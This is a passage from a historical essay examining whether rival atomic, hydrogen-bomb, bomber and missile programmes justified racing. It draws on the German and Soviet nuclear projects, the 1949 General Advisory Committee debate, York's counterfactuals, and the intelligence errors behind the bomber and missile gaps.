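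The argument is persuasive about what happened, but Popp and colleagues overstate it when they write that there is "absolutely no credibility" to the idea of Hitler's atomic bomb. Their own analysis makes a plutonium bomb very unlikely but not impossible, and it relies on figures that nobody had until the Manhattan Project was well advanced. If Germany had to start by mid-1940 to build a bomb in time, the danger was still real when Frisch and Peierls raised the alarm in March 1940. It had probably passed by the time the United States began to build its factories two years later, but nobody on the Allied side could have known that there was such a deadline.

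### Whether the Germans thought they were racing

The Germans do not seem to have thought that they were in a race. The German scientists held at Farm Hall greeted the news of Hiroshima with disbelief, and Heisenberg suggested that some American "dilettante" had bluffed the authorities. Two days before the bombing, Walther Gerlach, who had administered the uranium work since late 1943, told his colleagues that a British officer had asked him what the Germans had known about enemy research. He said he had replied, "Absolutely nothing. All the information we got was absurd."

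Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, looked for other signs of German knowledge and found little. Heisenberg recalled that an official had asked him in 1944 about a rumoured American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. In February 1945 the FBI reported that German intelligence had sent technical questions to a radio station that the Germans thought their own agent was running but the FBI controlled. They asked where the Americans made heavy water and whether they coated their uranium rods. Wellerstein thinks the questions came from somebody who was trying to build a reactor. Whoever asked them did not realise that the Americans already had enormous reactors at Hanford, which used graphite instead of heavy water.

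The recordings are difficult to use as evidence. The German originals have apparently disappeared, leaving only English translations, and the scientists may have suspected that the British were listening. Kurt Diebner, who had run a separate research group and was perhaps more likely to have heard intelligence reports, hardly spoke when the news came. But Wellerstein found consistent evidence that the Germans believed they were well ahead and expected the Allies to want to buy their reactor research after the war.

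The Allied programme therefore did not provoke the German one, which began independently and stayed small. It is harder to say what would have happened if Germany had learned of the Manhattan Project. Frisch and Peierls had worried that even a rumour might start a German scientist thinking along the same lines, and Allied secrecy may have helped keep the German project small.

### What the Allies believed in 1942

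Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence, *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013), describes near-panic among American scientists in the summer of 1942. They estimated that Germany was between six months and three years ahead. Arthur Compton, the Chicago physicist who led much of the early bomb work, warned in June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Some of his colleagues became so sure Germany would scatter radioactive material on Chicago at Christmas that they sent their families to the country.

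The belief that Germany was ahead rested on very little information from Germany. In June 1942 Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, reported that the Germans had a chain reaction going. He had heard this from a friend, who had heard it from the son of a German physicist. The next month Compton wrote of "apparently reliable information" that the Germans had achieved one, possibly because of the same story. No German reactor ever sustained a chain reaction. Other scientists took the American timetable and assumed that Germany had started a year earlier. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, admitted to the government that "almost no real information is available", but he still thought that the Germans might be six months or a year ahead.

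The fear also grew as the American work went well. Houghton explains that, by the spring of 1942, new measurements and calculations suggested a bomb would be smaller, quicker to build and more powerful than scientists had thought. American scientists reasoned that if they could build one, so could the Germans. Their success showed that a bomb was possible, but they could not learn from it whether Germany was building one.

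### What the Allies could have found out

The most accessible evidence was in print. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by scientists whom any German bomb project would have needed. Heisenberg published a book on cosmic rays based on a 1942 symposium, and Popp and colleagues write that Soviet scientists concluded from it that Germany was not working on a bomb. The Allies had stopped publishing on fission, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov correctly took their silence as a sign of a secret American project. The same reasoning applied to German journals would have suggested that Germany had no project on that scale.

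Some physicists in Britain checked German scientific publications for signs of a large atomic project. Peierls reviewed those for the first few years of the war and found "no large-scale project that required a major participation by scientists". Klaus Fuchs, another German-born physicist on the British project, examined a November 1941 German paper on the energy needed to separate uranium. He saw no attempt to apply the work to a large plant, though he warned that the paper could be a "blind". In August 1942 he and Peierls surveyed the previous six months of German literature and were again not very alarmed. According to Popp and colleagues, the Americans probably never studied German publications systematically in this way.

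Popular accounts often claim that Britain had much better evidence about the German project than it shared with the United States. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) cites a Norwegian informant's report that by the summer of 1942 the heavy-water plant was sending its output to just two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. The article takes this as confirmation that the German work was still experimental, and suggests that sharing it might have prevented the atomic age. But American atomic research was also at the laboratory stage that summer, so a German spy who tracked American supplies might have drawn the same mistaken conclusion. Tracking heavy-water deliveries also could not have revealed a separate plant for uranium-235.

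The best-known informant in these stories is Paul Rosbaud, a science editor in Germany who spied for MI6, the British intelligence service, under the code name Griffin. His biographer, Arnold Kramish, wrote that Rosbaud told the British that Germany had decided to give up on a bomb. A review in the Los Angeles Times, *The Griffin*, reports Kramish's finding that by the summer of 1943 British intelligence thought the German programme "was ceasing to be a source of grave anxiety". But Lustig, in *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, called Kramish's revelations "thinly documented". In a 2008 letter published by the American Physical Society, Lustig wrote that there was good evidence Rosbaud had made his report in 1942, but that MI6 was still keeping official confirmation secret. Rosbaud's nephew had gone to court to obtain the file, as Smith (2007) described in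 *Spy left out in the cold*, but lost. The German National Library (2023) still found little evidence of the espionage.

Rosbaud may well have told the British the truth in 1942, but historians do not know how MI6 assessed it or whom it told. The Americans had some access to British intelligence. From January 1944, Major Horace Calvert, an American intelligence officer, had a desk in the British atomic energy office, where his job was to collect what the British knew and send it to Washington.

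### Why reassuring evidence did not reassure

American intelligence officers took both the German articles and the lack of news about uranium as signs of a bomb programme. Houghton writes that they concluded the Nazis had allowed the articles to appear as a trick. Information about German rockets had reached the Allies, partly because people could watch the test flights, so the silence about uranium seemed to show that Germany was guarding that project even more closely.

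The suspicion was reasonable, because the Americans tried the same trick. Robert Norris, a biographer of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, describes it in a comment on Wellerstein's article. After the Americans caught some German agents in 1944, Groves had a message sent to Germany in their name, reporting that certain people at certain universities were doing a little atomic research. None of these people was involved in the Manhattan Project. Groves hoped the Germans would find a small academic programme more believable than no programme.

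On 4 March 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote to Major Robert Furman, Groves's head of foreign intelligence, about a paper by two of Heisenberg's co-workers. The paper gave a half-life for uranium-238, the common form of uranium, and taken at face value it suggested that the Germans were far behind. But Oppenheimer warned that it might show "a deliberate or a feigned or an enforced ignorance" on a decisive point. The paper had begun as a secret German report of January 1942, which somebody had apparently declassified and published unchanged.

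Some of the evidence was also alarming. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had been Heisenberg's mentor, escaped and reached the United States in December 1943, where he told Furman about a visit from Heisenberg in 1941. Bohr later wrote that Heisenberg had left him with the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. Their accounts of the meeting conflict, and both men wrote them down long afterwards. But if Bohr told Furman the same thing in 1943, American intelligence had heard from a very credible witness that the head of the German work was serious about a bomb.

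A calculation shows how the suspicion of deception weakens evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Germany has a large bomb programme. She expects its physicists to go on publishing normally in 90 per cent of cases if there is no programme, and in 20 per cent if there is one, either through carelessness or as a trick. When she sees normal publication, the chance of a programme falls to:

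(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18 per cent

That is a big drop, but the figure is still above the one-in-ten chance that justified racing in the previous section's example. A second, independent sign of the same strength, such as a reassuring report from an agent, would bring it down to about 5 per cent. But a German deception campaign could have produced both the articles and the report. An analyst who suspected deception would give the second sign much less weight, and their estimate might stay above one in ten however many such signs arrived. This is why the Allies needed evidence that Germany could not easily have staged, although the numbers here are invented.

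Groves sent the Alsos mission into Europe behind the advancing armies to find German scientists, uranium and documents. According to HistoryNet, clues in France and the Netherlands led the team to the university at Strasbourg, which Allied troops entered in November 1944. The German physicists there would not talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, read their papers. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would probably not get one soon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. Big Think adds that the papers showed the Germans did not know how to refine uranium-235. This exaggerates their ignorance, since Harteck and Groth had been working on centrifuges for three years.

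Alsos succeeded because its members could seize documents and question scientists on the spot, which only a conquering army could do in wartime. Before Alsos, Preston (2017) notes, each source gave the Allies only partial information.

### Whether starting was justified

The case for starting the Allied project is strong, judged by what was known at the time. Germany had physicists, uranium mines, excellent laboratories, captured Belgian uranium and the Norwegian heavy-water plant. Heisenberg had toured American universities in the summer of 1939, turned down several job offers and gone home, and most of the scientists who spoke to him concluded that he would serve his country in a war. Groves also thought that Germany might make plutonium faster by forcing prisoners to work without radiation protection. Popp and colleagues, writing eight decades later, think a German plutonium project probably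 would have done this.

Even a small chance of a German monopoly was a good reason to find out whether a bomb would work. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Britain, reached this conclusion very reluctantly. In 1939 he thought of building a bomb to deter Germany from using one, but he decided to work on it only after Germany overran Poland. Fear of Germany was "the only reason really why I worked on the bomb", he said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989.

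This justifies research in 1940 better than the certainty in 1942 that Germany was ahead. For two years the Americans had done little to build a bomb or to find out what Germany was doing. By November 1941 their government had spent only about $300,000 on fission research, so fear of Germany alone had not been enough to start a large programme. That also took greater confidence that a bomb would work, and the approach of war. American scientists began to gather intelligence on the German project in earnest only in the summer of 1942, and the army did not put Groves in charge of that work until more than a year later. Peierls's reviews show that better evidence was available. It probably would not have justified stopping, but it could have corrected the belief that Germany was a year or more ahead.

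### After the threat had gone

Rotblat left the project when he learned that its original purpose no longer applied. He had begun to doubt that purpose soon after he arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944. When he saw how many people and how much money the Americans needed, he found it hard to believe that Germany could do the same while fighting a losing war. Compton and his colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion two years earlier, when they took American progress as a sign that Germany must be close to a bomb.

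In October 1944 James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists on the project, told Rotblat that intelligence now showed that the Germans were not working on a bomb. The date surprised the historian interviewing Rotblat, since it was a month before the Alsos team reached Strasbourg, but Rotblat was certain of it because the news had made him decide to leave. He sailed for Britain in December. The museum calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons.

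The Manhattan Project continued without a pause. Its workforce had peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, and the first Hanford reactor had started in September. When the Strasbourg papers arrived, the Americans had built most of the expensive plants but had made very little of the material for bombs. Hanford began sending plutonium to Los Alamos early in 1945, and the first test took place in July, two months after Germany surrendered.

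Popp and colleagues attribute the decision to continue mainly to momentum. They write that by 1944 the project had become so costly and complex that there could be "no question but to continue". The timing supports them, because stopping in November would have meant abandoning the factories just as they were starting to produce. The money already spent was not in itself a good reason to spend more, but officials who had secretly committed about $2 billion had a strong incentive to produce a weapon.

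The United States was still at war with Japan, which gave it a reason beyond momentum to finish the bomb, but no reason to race. As Houghton explains, American intelligence had dismissed Japan as an atomic rival because it seemed to lack the raw materials, the industry and enough qualified physicists, and had shown no interest in a bomb. In a passage the museum quotes, Wellerstein writes that the goal moved gradually from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon, as attention shifted from Germany to Japan. He thinks this change in the project's goals, rather than a change of mind, explains why some scientists who had urged the project on, including Szilard, later opposed it.

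The evidence for a Soviet motive is weaker. Rotblat recalled that, at dinner with the Chadwicks in March 1944, Groves remarked that "one purpose of this project is to subdue the Russians". If Groves said this, at least one powerful official had a new rival in mind eight months before Strasbourg. But Rotblat was describing a private conversation 45 years later, and thought he might have mentioned it to only one colleague at the time. Even if he remembered it exactly, the remark shows what Groves thought, not why the government continued. The war with Japan and the nearly finished factories are enough to explain the decision to continue, though a wish for an advantage over the Soviet Union may have made it easier.

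The German threat may still have been more than an excuse. Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States investing so much in such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of the German project, or the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without the American one. If he is right, the mistaken fear of a German bomb is the main reason atomic bombs existed by the summer of 1945.

Few of the other scientists had a chance to reconsider when Rotblat did. Martin Sherwin, a historian who interviewed him, said that Los Alamos did not hear about the Alsos findings until much later. Army intelligence had compiled a file accusing Rotblat of planning to give secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that the accusation was false, but the security chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving, so he could not tell his colleagues that Germany had no bomb. The official explanation was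 that he was worried about his wife in Poland, from whom he had not heard for years.

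## The Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and its first hydrogen bomb of several megatons in November 1955. These are the strongest cases for the view that rivals will build a weapon anyway, since nobody doubts that both programmes were real and large. It is less clear that the Soviet Union would have built the bombs as quickly if the United States had not built its own. People in Moscow also made the same argument about the United States.

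### How the Soviet atomic project began

Soviet physicists worked on fission before the war, but their government did not expect a bomb in the foreseeable future. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, the government took more interest after the German invasion of June 1941, when Soviet intelligence learned that Britain and the United States were working on one. *Bomb Geographies* calls the Western efforts massive, although American spending was still tiny that year.

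According to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, at first feared that the reports were a trick to lure the Soviet Union into a costly scientific dead end. Material from John Cairncross, a British official who spied for Moscow, and later from a source inside the British project removed some of his doubts. According to the review *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, Beria was the first to draw Stalin's attention to the Western plans, in early 1942.

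Georgii Flerov, the physicist who had noticed that Western journals no longer published on fission, wrote to Stalin the same year. He urged Stalin to resume research and start making a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. This was the racing argument, and Flerov was right that a Western programme existed. The British and Americans had begun it because they feared Germany, not because of Soviet work.

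Stalin's first response was small. In September 1942 the State Defense Committee, in *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume its uranium research and report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. It also ordered the Academy to set up a nuclear laboratory, separate enough uranium-235 for experiments and design a laboratory centrifuge. Two years later Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, was still asking for proper support. In *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1944), he told Beria of the "colossal development" of uranium work abroad and called the Soviet position "completely unsatisfactory".

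The Soviet atomic project grew much larger after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, the State Defense Committee (1945) put Beria in charge of a Special Committee to direct all atomic work, including the production of a bomb. It moved the munitions minister to a new directorate that would run the laboratories and factories, and it told Beria to organise more spying on foreign bombs and uranium plants. Kurchatov (1946) recorded in *Notes on the discussion* that Stalin told him in January 1946 to work on "a Russian scale" without trying to save money. By the late 1940s the industry employed hundreds of thousands of people, including builders, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. The historian David Holloway, who used newly opened Russian archives, also describes a reluctant wartime project followed by a crash programme after Hiroshima,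 as summarised in Publishers Weekly's *Stalin and the Bomb*.

Espionage then helped the scientists work faster. Yakov Terletsky, a physicist who joined the secret police's atomic department after the war, found about 10,000 pages of mostly American reports in its safes, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*. They covered reactors, uranium separation plants and bomb testing. Soviet scientists also knew from August 1945 that an atomic bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they committed their money.

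### How much of it was provoked

Each time the Soviet government enlarged the project, it had just learned something about Western work. It issued the 1942 decree after receiving intelligence reports, and began the crash programme after Hiroshima. In the three years between, Kurchatov could not get the resources he wanted, even though his government knew that the Americans were far ahead. A reliable report of a rival programme was therefore enough to persuade the government to start research, but only a working bomb persuaded it to build an industry.

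The Soviet atomic bomb programme was real, but at least its pace was a response to the American bomb. Some of the programme was independent, since the 1942 decree ordered the academy to resume research it had begun before the war. A victorious Soviet Union with good physicists would probably have built a bomb eventually. But there is no sign that it would have made an all-out effort in 1945 if the United States had not just destroyed two cities with atomic bombs.

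For Soviet leaders, by contrast, the belief that a rival would build the bomb anyway was true, because the American programme was real and independent of theirs. By August 1945 the United States had already used the bomb, so they no longer had to predict what it would do. American restraint after that might have slowed the Soviet project, but it could not have removed the original reason for it.

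### The missed forecast

American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb, but expected it to take much longer than it did. Houghton writes that the consensus put the earliest probable date at 1953. In its own forecasts, which Steury (2005) traces in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the CIA allowed slightly more for the possibility of an early test.

| Date of forecast | When the CIA expected the first Soviet bomb |
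|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| 1 July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same as in July 1948 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts. The test came almost four years before the most probable date and about ten months before the earliest date, which the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* had called only "remotely possible".

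Western analysts based their forecasts of a Soviet bomb largely on uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the ore elsewhere. But Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

A source in a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, gave the analysts good reason to doubt their figures. In January 1947 he reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. American output was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium this pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and shipping papers later showed that some of it went to a Soviet uranium factory. Each month's shipment was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The CIA's analysts noted that this implied two large reactors,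 but they relied on an old estimate of ore reserves and decided that the Soviet Union could not have enough ore to supply them.

American officials also looked for the wrong kind of reactor. In a note attached to the July 1949 estimate, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department (1949) wrote that there was definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water. He thought that if the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, they could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. He had not heard even "low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. But the Soviet Union had chosen a graphite reactor to make its plutonium, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains.

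One accurate report may have made the CIA's forecast worse. According to the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, analysts had learned that slow progress was worrying the top Soviet leadership by mid-1947. This is quite believable, because the USSR Council of Ministers (1946) had scheduled the first tests for 1948. But the project could run more than a year behind that schedule and still finish long before the CIA expected.

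### Why intelligence failed against the Soviet Union

Houghton argues that the difference between the German and Soviet cases began with what Americans thought of the two countries' science. They admired and feared German physicists, so the government let General Groves bring all atomic intelligence under one command. Many thought Soviet science was backward, so after the war the government broke up his organisation and scattered its staff among several agencies. The CIA did not set up an Office of Scientific Intelligence until January 1949. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry to build a bomb in less than 20 years. Others reasoned that totalitarianism had prevented Germany from building one and would hold back the Soviet Union too. These beliefs produced reassuring forecasts, so nobody hurried to improve the intelligence behind them.

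This explains the neglect well, and the Bitterfeld reports support Houghton's view that Soviet secrecy was not the whole problem. But he gives Groves's organisation too much credit for its success against Germany. It settled the question of a German bomb only when the Alsos team read captured papers at Strasbourg, and American scientists were not going to follow an army to a Soviet reactor. Several of the analysts who misjudged the Soviet project had worked in Groves's intelligence section, and a central office might have dismissed the calcium evidence just as they did.

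Americans estimated the progress of both the German and Soviet programs by starting from their own timetable and adjusting it for their opinion of the rival. In 1942 they wrongly assumed that the Germans were a year or so ahead of it, and after the war they wrongly assumed that the Soviets would fall well behind it. York (1975), a former weapons laboratory director, points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that at the end of the war most American atomic scientists correctly estimated that the Soviet Union would need four or five years. The interval between the first American and Soviet tests was four years and six weeks.

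The Soviet bomb is a strong counterexample to the claim that governments usually exaggerate their rivals' programmes. But underestimating a rival can also intensify a race. York writes that the Soviet test surprised most officials, many of whom had forgotten or never heard the scientists' forecast, and that it seemed to require a response. Burr writes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that Moscow had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid spurring the American programme.

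### The debate over the hydrogen bomb

The most radical answer under discussion was the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". It would use an atomic explosion to fuse deuterium, the heavy hydrogen in heavy water, which would release far more energy. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more makes a bigger explosion, so only the size of the aircraft or ship carrying the bomb limited its power. American physicists had studied the idea for seven years but did not yet know how to make it work.

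The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start an all-out effort to build the Super. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949. The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended more research on producing uranium and plutonium, and more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. It also supported the "booster", an atomic bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to make its explosion more efficient. But no member would endorse a high-priority programme for the Super.

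The members gave a determined effort to build the Super a better than even chance of success within five years, and the Americans needed only three. Their main objection was moral. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, signed a majority annex warning that the Super "might become a weapon of genocide". They wanted an unconditional American commitment not to build it.

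The majority also answered the argument that the Soviet Union would build the weapon anyway. They thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would produce a Super within a decade, which proved too optimistic. They wrote that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from trying, and that the United States could retaliate against a Soviet Super with its large stock of atomic bombs. They therefore accepted that the Soviet Union might build the weapon whatever the United States did, but denied that it would be a disaster if the Soviets had it first.

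The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote the minority annex. They called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect an advanced programme when it led to a test, even without inspectors. The Americans had just detected the Soviet atomic test with such instruments. Fermi later told a government hearing that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (quoted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

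Supporters of the Super, led by Teller, replied that Soviet success was only a matter of time. They said that giving up the weapon would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. Secrecy made the debate hard for others to judge. Bundy wrote in The New York Review of Books that George Kennan, the State Department's senior adviser on the question, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. Without that number, Kennan could hardly assess the committee's claim that the existing bombs were enough.

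In January 1950 Truman rejected the committee's advice and ordered the programme to go ahead. By then Soviet scientists had been studying a hydrogen bomb for at least a year and a half.

### What the Soviet Union was already doing

In June 1948 the Soviet government told the physicist Igor Tamm to help Yakov Zeldovich's team study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. According to AIP's *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, Tamm formed a group that included his former student Andrei Sakharov. The atomic bomb still had priority. York says that high-priority hydrogen bomb programmes began in both the United States and the Soviet Union in late 1949 or early 1950, after both had studied the subject seriously for some years.

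Truman's order therefore did not start the Soviet programme, though earlier American research may have encouraged it. Klaus Fuchs attended a secret conference on the Super that Teller chaired at Los Alamos in April 1946, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1990). Fuchs, the physicist who had examined German papers for the British, was also a Soviet spy. Two years before they gave Tamm his assignment, Soviet leaders could have learned from Fuchs that the Americans took the Super seriously.

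Fuchs could not have told the Soviets how to build the hydrogen bomb that eventually worked. He confessed in January 1950, and Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find the design until 1951. It let a small atomic explosion ignite an almost unlimited amount of fusion fuel. The Americans first tested it on 1 November 1952, in a device called Mike that exploded with the force of 10 million tons of TNT.

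The first Soviet test that involved fusion followed on 12 August 1953, nine months after Mike. The short gap made the race look very close, but York explains that the Soviet device was a different kind of weapon, which used a comparatively large atomic explosion to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel. It was probably weaker than the biggest American atomic bomb, which had a yield of 500,000 tons. The United States had skipped this type of design, which suggests that Soviet physicists were not simply copying American work. They tested a true superbomb on 22 November 1955, three years after Mike.

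### The proposal to postpone the first test

In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, tried to have the Mike test postponed. He was serving with Oppenheimer on a panel that advised the State Department on disarmament. The test was due three days before a presidential election, and Bush thought it wrong to confront the next president with a weapon that already existed. The government went ahead on schedule. Bush told Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 that the test had ended the chance of the only agreement he thought possible with the Soviet Union, a promise by both sides not to test hydrogen bombs. Such an agreement would have needed no inspectors, because each country could have detected the other's explosions.

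Bush asked for much less than the General Advisory Committee had. American scientists could have continued their research and kept a device ready in case the Soviet Union tested one first. A delay of some months would also have done little harm, since the first comparable Soviet test was three years away, though nobody in Washington knew that. But Stalin was still in power and his scientists were preparing their own test, so he might have refused a ban, or accepted one and continued the research. Even if he had refused, the United States would have been roughly where it was, with a device ready to test.

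### Sakharov and York on American restraint

Sakharov, who later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, wrote in his 1990 memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing could have dissuaded them from developing it. He believed they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and tried to exploit it.

Sakharov had been on the project since 1948 and had no reason to flatter Stalin. But he was a young physicist when Truman made his decision and took no part in Stalin's discussions, so his view of what the leaders thought was an informed guess. The other evidence supports him. Soviet leaders "did not need any persuasion" to build the hydrogen bomb, according to AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, and Stalin had already spent enormous sums on the atomic bomb while his country was in ruins.

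York asked how much danger would have resulted if the United States had followed the General Advisory Committee's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored the American example. To answer this, he compared the real dates with those in two imaginary histories.

| First test of a superbomb | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 1952 | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | Between September 1955 and April 1956 |
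| Soviet Union | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In both alternatives, the Soviet Union carries out its August 1953 test as it did in reality. The Americans detect it, realise that it involved fusion and begin a crash programme. They had taken a little under three years to get from Truman's order to the Mike test, and the same interval from August 1953 would put a comparable American test in about April 1956. York thought they would probably have been quicker, because they would have had more political support, better computers, and several more years of theory and booster research.

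The two alternatives differ only in how soon the Soviet Union tests its superbomb. York thought the Soviet Union would have needed some years longer without the Mike test, which showed that a much better design existed. Soviet scientists might also have learned something about that design from Mike's radioactive fallout. In his worst case, they needed no such help, and the Soviet Union could have been ahead by about five months. York argued that this lead would not have mattered, because building a large number of weapons usually takes several years after a first test. Meanwhile, the United States would still have had its atomic bombs, including some with a yield of 500,000 tons of TNT, and a greater capacity to produce new weapons.

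York's most probable alternative is less well supported than his worst case. He said only that fallout "may well have" helped Soviet scientists, and he wrote in 1975, long before the Soviet archives opened. He also assumed that the Americans would find the Teller-Ulam design on time. Yet Teller and Ulam thought of it during calculations for an experiment that the United States had added to its programme in response to the first Soviet atomic test. Without an all-out programme, the Americans might not have run that experiment, and nobody can be sure when they would have found the design. If they had needed two more years, the Soviet Union could have had time to deploy some weapons before them. But the United States would still have had its atomic bombs, and York's argument relied mainly on those.

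Sakharov and York therefore disagree less than they seem to. Sakharov thought Stalin would not have stopped, and York assumed the same. In terms of the earlier calculation, a rival programme was almost certain, but York thought that *H*, the harm of holding back, was small. Sakharov's judgement of Stalin does not settle how dangerous waiting would have been.

Stalin died in March 1953. York's best hope was that, without an American crash programme, neither side would find the superbomb design until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, since both were more interested in arms limits than their predecessors. He put the chance of success at much less than even but thought it worth a small risk. Sakharov's argument about Stalin and Beria does not rule this out, but it suggests that American restraint would have been one-sided for the first few years.

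Of the rival weapons programmes, the Soviet hydrogen bomb comes closest to being both real and independent. Soviet scientists were studying the bomb before Truman's decision in 1950, and an American refusal that year would almost certainly not have ended their work. American supporters of the hydrogen bomb correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would build one. It is less certain that the Soviet work was independent of earlier American research, because Klaus Fuchs had passed information to the Soviet Union. The American Mike test may also have sped up the last stage.

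Truman could not have known York's dates in January 1950. Intelligence had just badly underestimated the Soviet Union, so he had good reason to distrust anyone who promised him several years' warning. But the General Advisory Committee had already told his officials that atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with if the Soviet Union built a Super first. The officials could have tested that claim against the size of the American stockpile without knowing anything about the Soviet programme.

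## The bomber gap and the missile gap

The Soviet Union did build the long-range bombers and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that Americans feared in the 1950s, but in far smaller numbers than American intelligence had forecast. The errors are easy to measure because the forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, many of which the government has since declassified. These were the formal joint judgements of the US intelligence agencies, and they often included dissents.

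### The bomber gap

The bomber scare centred on the Bison, a new Soviet heavy jet bomber. American analysts knew the aircraft existed but had little information about Soviet production. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA, they relied instead on mistaken assumptions about how many bombers Soviet planners would need. They also expected a large fleet of tankers to refuel the bombers on the way to America, although the Soviet Air Force had no experience of refuelling in flight. The CIA at first accepted the Air Force's projections, and the forecasts led to a public outcry.

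| Soviet aircraft | American forecast | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700–800 (estimates of 1955–57) | Never more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers |
| Tankers | 850 by 1959 (estimate of 1954); 350–400 by 1960–61 (estimate of 1956) | About 70 |
| Medium bombers | About 700 by 1958 (estimates of 1954–57) | More than 1,400 by 1960 |

The agencies overestimated the number of Soviet aircraft that could reach the United States and underestimated the number meant for targets in Europe and Asia. Garthoff calls this mirror-imaging, because the analysts assumed that Soviet planners had American priorities. But American and allied nuclear forces were stationed close to Soviet borders, and Soviet planners wanted weapons that could hit them.

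The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, provided the first good test of the belief. Between 20 June and 10 July 1956, U-2 pilots made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, the photographs disproved the Air Force's claim that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bison bombers. Garthoff writes that official forecasts remained too high through 1957, and that the fear subsided by 1958, after the CIA had used U-2 photographs to study the aircraft factories in detail.

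### How the missile gap arose

American forecasts of the first Soviet ICBMs were fairly accurate until the Soviet Union tested one. From 1954 the United States followed Soviet missile tests by radar from Turkey. In forecasts made between then and March 1957, its intelligence agencies expected the first missiles to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction", the agencies changed the expected date to 1958 or 1959. In December 1957 they forecast up to 500 missiles by mid-1961.

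The Gaither Report reached President Eisenhower on 7 November 1957, a few weeks before that forecast. Written by a committee of outside experts first led by Rowan Gaither, it warned that the Soviet Union was moving ahead in missiles and urged the government to build more missiles and protect its bombers. The main fear was that Soviet missiles could destroy American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. The report was secret, but its conclusions soon leaked to the press.

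American analysts knew a lot about the Soviet missile but almost nothing about how many there were. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimating office, drafted a briefing note that the agency later filed with its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He wrote that the evidence on testing was reasonably firm, but that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that the intelligence agencies would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers because they considered the missile the one threat to which the United States had no answer, and because American military planners needed figures.

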